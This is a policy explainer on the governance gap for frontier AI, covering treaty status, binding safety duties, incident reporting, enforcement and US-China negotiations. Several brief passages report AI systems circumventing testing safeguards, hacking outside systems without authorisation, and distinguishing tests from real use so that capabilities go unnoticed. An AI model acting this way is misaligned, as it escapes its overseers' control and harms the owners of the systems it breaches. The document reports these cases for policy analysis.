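# The governance gap for frontier AI: treaties, binding safety duties, reporting and enforcement

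## What the governance gap is said to be

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The "governance gap" is a common name for the claim that public rules have fallen behind these models. People who make the claim usually mean four things: no international treaty covers the models, the companies that train them have no binding safety duty, nobody has to report accidents to a public body, and there is little enforcement of the rules that do exist. These are separate statements about law, so a single statute can make one of them false while the others remain true.

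### The models, the companies and the harms

A general-purpose model can write text, produce software or operate a computer, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job. Developers build such a model by running very large amounts of data through a network of connected units and adjusting the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies try. Fortune (2026), explaining the phrase "frontier labs", named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their competitors include Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China.

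Definitions of frontier AI differ. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from a China-based international body, defines it by capability and gives no fixed threshold. Legislators mostly set thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. The EU's strictest duties start at 10^25 operations. California and New York start at 10^26 and aim their main duties at developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports, based on figures from the research group Epoch AI, that in May 2026 three models were above the higher threshold and about fifteen more were between the two.

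The debate concerns a few severe harms, including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues described a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find thousands of vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back.

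The third harm is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, but their evidence stops before December 2025. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times had reported by September 2026 that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The reported hacking falls well short of an irrecoverable loss of control, but it makes the older judgement a poor guide to the present.

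### What would make each claim true or false

A treaty in force binds the states that have ratified it. The first claim would therefore be false if such a treaty required the states where frontier developers work, above all the United States and China, to limit or supervise what those developers do. The Council of Europe has a convention on AI, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference. These agreements disprove the broader claim that no international agreement deals with AI, but neither limits frontier development. An agreement between the United States and China to limit it looked unlikely in October 2026, when President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

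Whether the claim about safety duties is true depends on what counts as a safety duty, and much of the disagreement about the gap is over that definition. Suppose a law makes a company publish its safety plan but lets the company decide what goes in it. The duty is binding, since a public body or court can enforce it, but the company can comply with a weak plan. People who count this as a safety duty will call the claim false, while those who mean a duty to be safe, to a standard that the public sets, will call it largely true.

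The standard for reporting is a law that requires a developer to tell a public body, within a set time, that a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm. Publishing test results on a company website does not meet this standard, and neither do voluntary agreements to let a government test models early, such as those the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has made with five companies.

Whether enforcement is lacking is harder to settle because it depends partly on what regulators have done. A regulator may have the legal power to investigate and fine but lack staff who can judge the technical evidence, or it may have the staff and never open a case. The claim that there is "little enforcement" can therefore stay true for years after a law takes effect.

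### Promises, laws and the ladder of duties

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu describes it as a one-page text that asks for four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. So if a signatory dismisses its outside evaluators, the accord gives regulators and courts no power to fine the company or make it reinstate them.

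That may not matter much while every company wants to keep its word, but it matters more when caution would set a company back. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that each company can slow only its own pace, and that one that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. A law, unlike one company's promise, can bind all the companies within its reach at once.

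Promises and laws do mix. A legislature can require a company to keep to its own published plan, which turns a promise into something enforceable. The EU does something different: its AI Act is binding, while the code of practice that spells out how to comply is a voluntary document that companies choose to sign. For this reason it helps to rank duties by how much they demand of a developer:

1. Publish a plan. The developer must write and publish a safety framework, but decides what the framework requires.
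2. Keep to the plan. A public body can act against a developer that departs from what it published.
3. Reduce risk to a required level. The law sets how much risk may remain, and the developer has to get below it.
4. Obtain approval before release. The developer may not release the model until a public body agrees.

Most of the law so far sits on the lower rungs. CSIS compared nine texts, including six US state bills, the EU code and one company's own proposal, and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Mitigation belongs on the third rung only if someone other than the developer decides how much is enough. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, a commentary from April 2026, criticizes the EU rules for requiring developers to reduce systemic risk without specifying how much, by what means or how to measure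 the reduction. On that reading, the EU rules fall somewhere between the second and third rungs.

### From the International AI Safety Report to the commentary

The International AI Safety Report began when governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared assessment of the evidence on advanced AI. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They called risk management "largely voluntary", but added that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements.

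They also explained why outsiders find it hard to check on developers. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves afterwards. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold important information. These points concern testing and disclosure rather than law, but they affect how much a law could achieve with the testing methods available.

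Some commentators drew stronger conclusions than the report. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* stayed close to the original, repeating that only a limited number of jurisdictions had put risk management into law. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by the British research institute BISI, asked whether voluntary frameworks were adequate and noted that the European Commission's enforcement powers would begin on 2 August 2026. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* went furthest. It quoted the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, comparing the case for international agreement with the management of nuclear risks, and said there was no credible way to verify developers' claims about their models and no standard procedure for reporting serious incidents.

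Its main example is Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, which from December 2025 produced thousands of sexualised images of real people an hour without their consent, including images of minors. "Ungoverned" is a poor description of what followed, since Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, French authorities raided offices in Paris, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter. xAI then blocked the images in the places where they were illegal. The episode is good evidence that national authorities failed to coordinate, but weak evidence that they lacked power. Because most countries already had laws against such images, it also provides little evidence about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

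Anthropic's Mythos model is a better test. Anthropic decided on its own to withhold the model from general release, gave access to a group of critical-infrastructure providers, and committed $100 million to help them fix their systems. Just Security complained that no regulator could have demanded this and no government could have stopped a company that chose otherwise. That was a fair description of safety law in April 2026, but it was soon out of date. CSIS notes that on 12 June the US government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model. The EU's powers began in August. Export control is a trade and security instrument, with no safety standard that a developer could read in advance and try to meet, but the directive showed that a government could stop many people from using a frontier model.

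### Two attempts to measure the gap

Franklin (2026) tried to quantify the claim in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a study posted on an online forum in April. Franklin scored 21 governance texts, including the EU AI Act, company frameworks and the Bletchley summit declaration, against each of 29 risks. A text got 0 if it did not mention the risk, 1 if it only acknowledged it, 2 if it contained specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body backed those provisions.

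The average score over all 609 pairs of text and risk was 0.64 out of 3. Franklin then grouped the risks into eight areas. Of the 168 pairs of text and area, 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3. Nearly all of the enforceable provisions came from the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. Alignment and control was the best-covered area, at 1.04, and economic risk was the worst covered, at 0.30. On alignment and control, Anthropic's voluntary framework scored 2.3, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act.

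The scale gives a 2 to both recommended practices and legal requirements, so a company's detailed promise can outscore a terse statute even though the company may withdraw the promise at any time. Averaging the scores can also hide binding rules. If one law covered a risk completely and the other twenty texts ignored it, the average for that risk would be 0.14, even though every developer under that law would face an enforceable duty. Each new declaration of principles lowers the average without weakening any rule. One person assigned the scores, which describe only the texts' wording, and Franklin concedes that even a 3 reflects "intent as opposed to efficacy". The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title: few of the prominent texts attach penalties to anything, and those that do are European.

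The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, rather than texts, on 22 indicators, using information up to 31 August 2026. Researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the writing. More than half of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for laws, policies and ethical rules, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth for controls on deployment. This evidence is newer than Franklin's and closer to practice, though it also comes from public descriptions of what exists. A country with no frontier developer counts as much as one with several, so the shares do not show how many frontier models escape a reporting duty. Still, both assessments broadly find that governments have written many principles and far fewer working controls.

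### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

One explanation for that shape is that legal institutions change more slowly than the technologies they deal with, which scholars of technology law call the pacing problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the example of the US Copyright Act of 1976, whose drafters tried to write in technology-neutral terms but still did not foresee the disputes that home video recorders and digital streaming would cause. Lawmakers in this position must choose between regulating without enough facts, or "reckless action", and "paralysis".

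The EU AI Act fits the pattern. Franklin estimates that it took roughly three years to go from proposal to enforcement, while autonomous agents were deployed two years after GPT-4. For frontier models, the delay was more than five years. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, legislators had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared, and enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026.

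The problem is easy to overstate, because courts can also apply existing law to AI. Courts that apply broad statutes or common-law doctrines can often respond faster than legislatures, as *Law Proofing the Future* also argues. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of work on global AI governance, adds that AI mostly speeds up and alters activities that existing jurisdictions already cover, unlike space travel or the early internet. Fraud committed with a chatbot, for example, is still illegal. The argument is weaker for the training and release of a dangerous model before anyone has been harmed, since courts usually need an injury before they can act.

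The Collingridge dilemma, described in 1980 by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, would remain even if parliaments acted faster. Early in a technology's life people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they do know, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Bengio and colleagues restate the problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed.

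Two features of frontier AI make the later stage harder. Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them, and they commit large sums of money early. Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to an estimated $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to *Who Can Say No?*, and many of those commitments run for years. Regulators who want to slow development now have to deal with contracts already signed.

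Collingridge did not mean the dilemma as a reason to give up on early regulation, though people often cite it as one. His best-known remedy is to prefer technologies whose errors people can correct. Genus and Stirling list other remedies of his that later writers have neglected, such as keeping several technical options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing how deeply it becomes entrenched. Applied to AI, his advice suggests favouring rules that governments can revise as evidence comes in, and taking more care with irreversible steps, such as releasing weights, than with steps a company can reverse.

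### The four claims in December 2026

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No treaty | True of frontier development: no treaty in force limits or supervises it. Broader agreements on AI exist. |
| No binding safety duty | False in the EU and California, and from the start of 2027 in New York and Illinois. Still true of a fixed legal limit on risk in those places. |
| No mandatory reporting | False in the EU and California, with New York and Illinois to follow. True in many other countries. |
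| Little enforcement | Partly true. Enforceable duties began in California in January 2026, and the EU gained its powers over general-purpose models in August. |

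## International agreements on AI: what has been signed and what has been proposed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has written a treaty on AI, known for short as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. It was not in force in early December 2026, and even in force it would require little of frontier developers. Governments and campaigners have since made proposals aimed more directly at frontier AI, several of them in autumn 2026, but none has yet led to a binding text.

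### From a signed text to a treaty in force

A treaty takes effect in stages, and most confusion about this one comes from mixing them up.

| Stage | What it does | The AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Fixes the wording | Negotiators finished the text in March 2024, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers then approved it |
| Signature | Signals an intention to join | Open since 5 September 2024, with 21 signatories |
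| Ratification | Commits a signatory to be bound | The EU, on 15 May 2026 |
| Entry into force | Makes the duties binding on those that have ratified | Needs four more ratifications |

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, a country that has signed a treaty should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. It does not yet have to do what the treaty says.

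Under Article 30 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), five signatories must ratify, including at least three Council of Europe members, before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification in late October 2026. The convention therefore could not be in force by early December, because even if four more governments had ratified before the end of October, it would not have taken effect until 1 February 2027.

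On 11 March, the European Parliament consented to the EU's ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention (CADE, *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention*, 2026). The vote was 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions (HowTheyVote.eu, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2026). The EU ratified the convention in May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

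The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council members. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed in its own name. Unless one does, those three ratifications will have to come from the 15 Council members that have signed, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

Many websites nonetheless report that the treaty is in force. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) carries an August 2025 update announcing that the convention had enough ratifications, including those of the United Kingdom, France and Norway, to take effect on 1 November 2025. But the Dutch record shows that Britain and Norway have signed without ratifying, and it does not list France at all. The Council of Europe's web page may add to the confusion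 by listing the EU under "Parties", although the convention does not yet bind anyone.

China has not signed the convention either, and for now it cannot join. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the other states that helped draft the convention may sign it, and China is in none of these groups. Article 31 lets the Council invite other countries to join, but only after the convention enters into force and if every party agrees.

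### What the convention would require

The convention would bind governments, which would then regulate companies through their own laws. Its stated aim is to make everything done with an AI system, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments would have to uphold principles such as human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and reliability, and give people a way to challenge what AI systems do to them. For example, a person who loses a welfare payment on the advice of an AI system should be able to get enough information to contest the decision and have an authority to complain to.

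Article 16 comes closest to addressing frontier safety. Each government must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, and must monitor for harm. "Where appropriate", it must require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. It must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban.

The convention imposes these duties without naming any dangerous capabilities, setting a training compute threshold, or specifying test results that a model must achieve. A government could comply by requiring developers to test their models, without deciding which results should keep a model off the market. The convention also measures risk by the effect on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a standard that suits discrimination or surveillance better than a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

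An engineered pandemic would violate the right to life on an enormous scale, so a human rights treaty has some bearing on it. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that the convention obliges states to regulate private companies and to act before people come to harm, and that its abstract wording does not necessarily weaken these duties.

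On that reading, a government that ignored a known danger from a frontier model might breach the convention. But the convention doesn't specify how safe a developer's model has to be. Stoyanova makes a related distinction between the convention, which is not a product safety regime, and the EU AI Act, which draws on product safety law.

### Defence, national security and research

Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention entirely. A government also does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions.

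Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption" and notes that, according to the convention's official explanatory report, the exemption applies regardless of what type of entity does the work. A private contractor can therefore benefit too. "Blanket" is a little strong, given the condition about international law, but that condition mostly repeats duties governments already have.

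The exemption applies to activities, which makes it awkward for general-purpose models. The same model can answer customer emails and search a foreign government's network for vulnerabilities. A government could apply the convention to the emails and exempt the hacking, even though the hacking depends on the capability that worries people most.

The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the concern about loss of control is about this period, when a developer is training a model or testing it internally. The convention would arguably cover a test in which a model broke into a hospital's computers. If a test stayed inside the developer's own systems, the convention would add little beyond a general duty on governments to exchange information about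 risks, including those that arise in research.

### The choice about private companies

Private companies build almost all frontier models, so the part of Article 3 that covers them matters most. Subparagraph (a) applies the whole convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, for instance under a government contract. Subparagraph (b) covers everything else companies do, and requires each government to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. The government can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration at any time.

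The Treaty Database listed three such declarations by late October 2026. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act and other EU law. The European Commission (2025) had drafted that commitment when it proposed that the EU join. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The United States and Britain had not made a declaration.

"Other appropriate measures" could require very little. The explanatory report, which Stoyanova quotes, says the obligation "does not necessarily require additional legislation" and that governments may rely on administrative and voluntary measures. The United States could therefore ratify the convention and argue that the voluntary accord its leading developers signed at the White House in September 2026 already meets the obligation. Other parties might object, but under Article 29 they could only seek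 to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means.

Earlier drafts were stricter. Stoyanova recounts that the drafts published in June 2022 and February 2023 covered AI activities by public and private bodies and gave individuals specific rights, such as having a person review a decision. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies and most of those rights. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had always held that a binding instrument should cover private actors.

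Civil society groups blamed the United States and other non-members for weakening the text. They may be right, but the Council of Europe keeps negotiating positions confidential, and Stoyanova found it hard to document the influence of individual states.

The Council of Europe deliberately chose a framework convention, which sets principles first and leaves detail for later. A 2020 feasibility study for the organisation argued that detailed obligations would be premature, that rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and that states would accept a looser treaty more readily. The last prediction has held only for signatures, since no individual country had ratified the convention more than two years after it opened.

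### Checking compliance

Governments that have ratified the convention would meet in a Conference of the Parties, which could recommend how to interpret the convention and consider changes to it. Each government would have two years from becoming a party to report on what it had done, and would report periodically after that. Each would also need at least one independent national body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. This requirement is the strongest part of the arrangement, because an independent regulator could examine companies if national law gave it the power.

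There is no inspectorate, court or penalty at the international level. Verification would depend mainly on governments' reports of their own conduct. A government that disliked a recommendation could ignore it, or leave the convention after roughly three to four months' notice.

In the EU, entry into force would change little for frontier developers, since the AI Act already binds them in far more detail. In the United States, the effect would depend on whether the government ratified the convention and what declarations it made. In the longer term, the convention may be useful as a base for stricter rules. Its preamble allows for further instruments, and there is a precedent in the Montreal Protocol, which added specific limits to the general Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. A frontier AI protocol would have to be negotiated and ratified separately, and an amendment to the convention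 would take effect only after every party had accepted it.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has the advantage that both the United States and China are members. In August 2025 its General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other groups discuss policy. Speaking for the EU at the Dialogue's launch in New York, Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, called the launch a milestone in international cooperation (European Union, *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026.

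The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue is a forum for discussing it, but neither can impose rules on states or companies. They could still make a treaty easier to write, since governments that disagree about what frontier models can do are unlikely to agree on where to set a limit.

### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), published on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026. It warned that without binding international rules, risks ranging from engineered pandemics to large-scale disinformation would grow.

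The signatories were influential people, but they could not commit any government. Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached such an agreement.

A binding agreement was never likely in the time the campaign allowed. The Council of Europe began work on its convention in 2019 and did not open it for signature until 2024, and the text avoided most of the difficult questions about frontier AI. A political declaration would have been quicker, and the campaign's wording might have allowed one as a first step, but it would not have provided the binding rules the campaigners said were necessary.

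### The Finnish-Norwegian call

In September 2026 sitting leaders took up part of the same agenda. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a statement on 21 September that is available in full as President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made three requests:

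1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and should give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
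3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The frontier AI control call published by the Dutch government uses the word "mandatory" only in its request to companies about their own protocols. A company can use such a protocol to make its staff test, but the call does not ask anyone to pass the law needed to bind the company itself. The call is therefore weaker than the demand for mandatory testing before release that Stanciuc (2026) described in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

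The request about a new institution is more ambitious, because a frontier treaty would need common standards and verification. But the leaders asked UN members only to "explore" the idea. The institution would convene governments if a model crossed a threshold, and the call leaves open what they could do next. The Red Lines campaign, by contrast, wanted limits that nobody would be allowed to cross.

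Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the call at its launch, according to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, though the statement remained open to them.

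Those absences limit what the call can achieve, because the leading frontier developers are all based in the United States or China. Among the supporters, the European Commission has the most legal power over these companies, and that power comes from the AI Act, which already applied to them.

Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced in November that frontier AI safety would be the country's main focus when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026).

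### The Paris declaration

According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies met in Paris on 9 November 2026 and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The pledge resembles parts of the Finnish-Norwegian call, but the companies made promises themselves instead of only receiving requests. Developers had also made their own commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024.

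The Prime Minister of Canada published the text as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) labels it a "diplomatic statement", which accurately describes its legal status. The declaration acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. A company that broke its promise to share a warning would face embarrassment at most, unless a national law already required the report.

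### The proposals from Singapore, Canada and Britain

Singapore has suggested a framework convention on AI. Unlike the autumn declarations, a convention would bind the states that ratified it. It would probably begin with only general principles and a set of institutions, leaving any limits on frontier models to later protocols. The Council of Europe's experience suggests checking whether a new text covers private companies directly and how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect. Requiring both the United States and China to ratify might prevent the convention from ever taking effect, but dropping that requirement could leave most of the developers uncovered.

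Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board brings together national financial authorities to agree on non-binding standards, which members then put into their own law. A technology board on the same model could start work without years of ratification. Its influence would depend on national regulators with real powers over AI companies, and many countries have no such regulators.

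Britain did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian call but has its own initiative. Stanciuc reported in September that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, named the plan the Manchester Compact and said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

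On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their countries' initiatives could reinforce cooperation in international bodies. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

The G20 is an attractive forum because all six of the major countries missing from the September call are members. But its leaders usually work by consensus, so Britain would have to find wording that both the United States and China could accept. G20 declarations are also political statements rather than treaties. If the Manchester Compact takes that form, it could commit the most important governments in principle to disclosure and independent checks, but each would still have to pass its own laws before developers had to comply.

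## Why there is no treaty on frontier AI

By early December 2026 the United States and China had begun to talk about AI but had not agreed to negotiate any limit on frontier models. The usual explanations are the rivalry between the two countries, the difficulty of checking compliance, the lack of an agreed definition, the speed of the technology, the money at stake, and distrust among countries that have no frontier developer. Some of these obstacles would block any treaty, while others would block only a strict one.

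### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. A White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was hopeful about the meeting, saying it had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford University's DigiChina, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

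The summer's meetings did not bring the US and China together. The Shanghai agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization came in July, and a Brookings briefing for a policy dialogue that month was titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

The White House announced that Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September had produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for the U.S. and Chinese governments to report serious AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

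According to China's account of the talks, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi proposed that China and the United States continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. Xi also called for AI to stay under human control, a principle any government can endorse while its companies train larger models. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and in October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

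The talks continued anyway. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

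Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it covers only military use of AI and would not limit what a company may train. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

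The European Union renewed its push for a global AI pact after the US midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, saw an opening in working with Congress but expected it to take time. Congress can hold hearings and pass laws, but only the president can negotiate a treaty for the United States, and two-thirds of senators must then consent.

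### The argument from rivalry

The most common explanation has three premises.

1. Each country expects a large military and economic advantage from having the best models.
2. Neither can be sure that the other would keep to a limit.
3. A country that held back while its rival did not would be worse off than if both had raced.

If all three are true, neither country will hold back.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, traced China's determination to its missing the industrial revolution and the resulting century of humiliation. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a study from Oxford, found no clear case of major powers restricting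 a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude the opposite in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. A small example helps show what would have to be true for them to be right.

### A two-state example

Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing. The scores below are invented, and a higher score is better.

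| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **State A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so it "dominates" restraint, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had shown restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Signing a treaty doesn't help by itself, since a state that breaks its promise while the other keeps it still gets 4.

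With inspectors, a state that cheats is caught with probability *p*. If it is caught, both states race and it gets 2. Otherwise it gets 4. On average, cheating yields 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 4 − 2*p*. Restraint yields 3, so it is the better choice when *p* is greater than one half. With a 30% chance of detection, cheating yields 3.4 and a selfish state cheats. With an 80% chance, cheating yields 2.4 and the state complies as long as it expects the other to do so.

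Inspection can therefore work without being perfect, but the threshold of one half depends on the scores. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 4, *p* would have to exceed 90%. A government that thinks the winner will dominate the world needs much better inspection than one that expects a few years' advantage in software exports.

In the final case there are no inspectors, but a state racing alone also fears losing control of what it builds, so its score for racing alone falls from 4 to 2. If B restrains, A now gets 3 from restraint and only 2 from racing. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, because neither state gains by leaving it. But if B races, A still gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing, so mutual racing is stable too. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these scores, A should restrain only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do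 the same. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could supply that confidence without trust.

So Martin and Kelly's conclusion is plausible if both governments fear losing control, but it fails if only one does. A government that still scores racing alone at 4 will race whatever its rival does, and the rival, knowing this, will race too. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that in September Xi took a more measured tone on the risks than Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Leaders' public remarks are an unreliable guide to what their governments believe, but these give little reason to think that both governments fear losing control.

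The example leaves out a lot:

- The states choose once. Real governments deal with each other for years, so they can start with small steps and punish cheating later, which makes cooperation easier.
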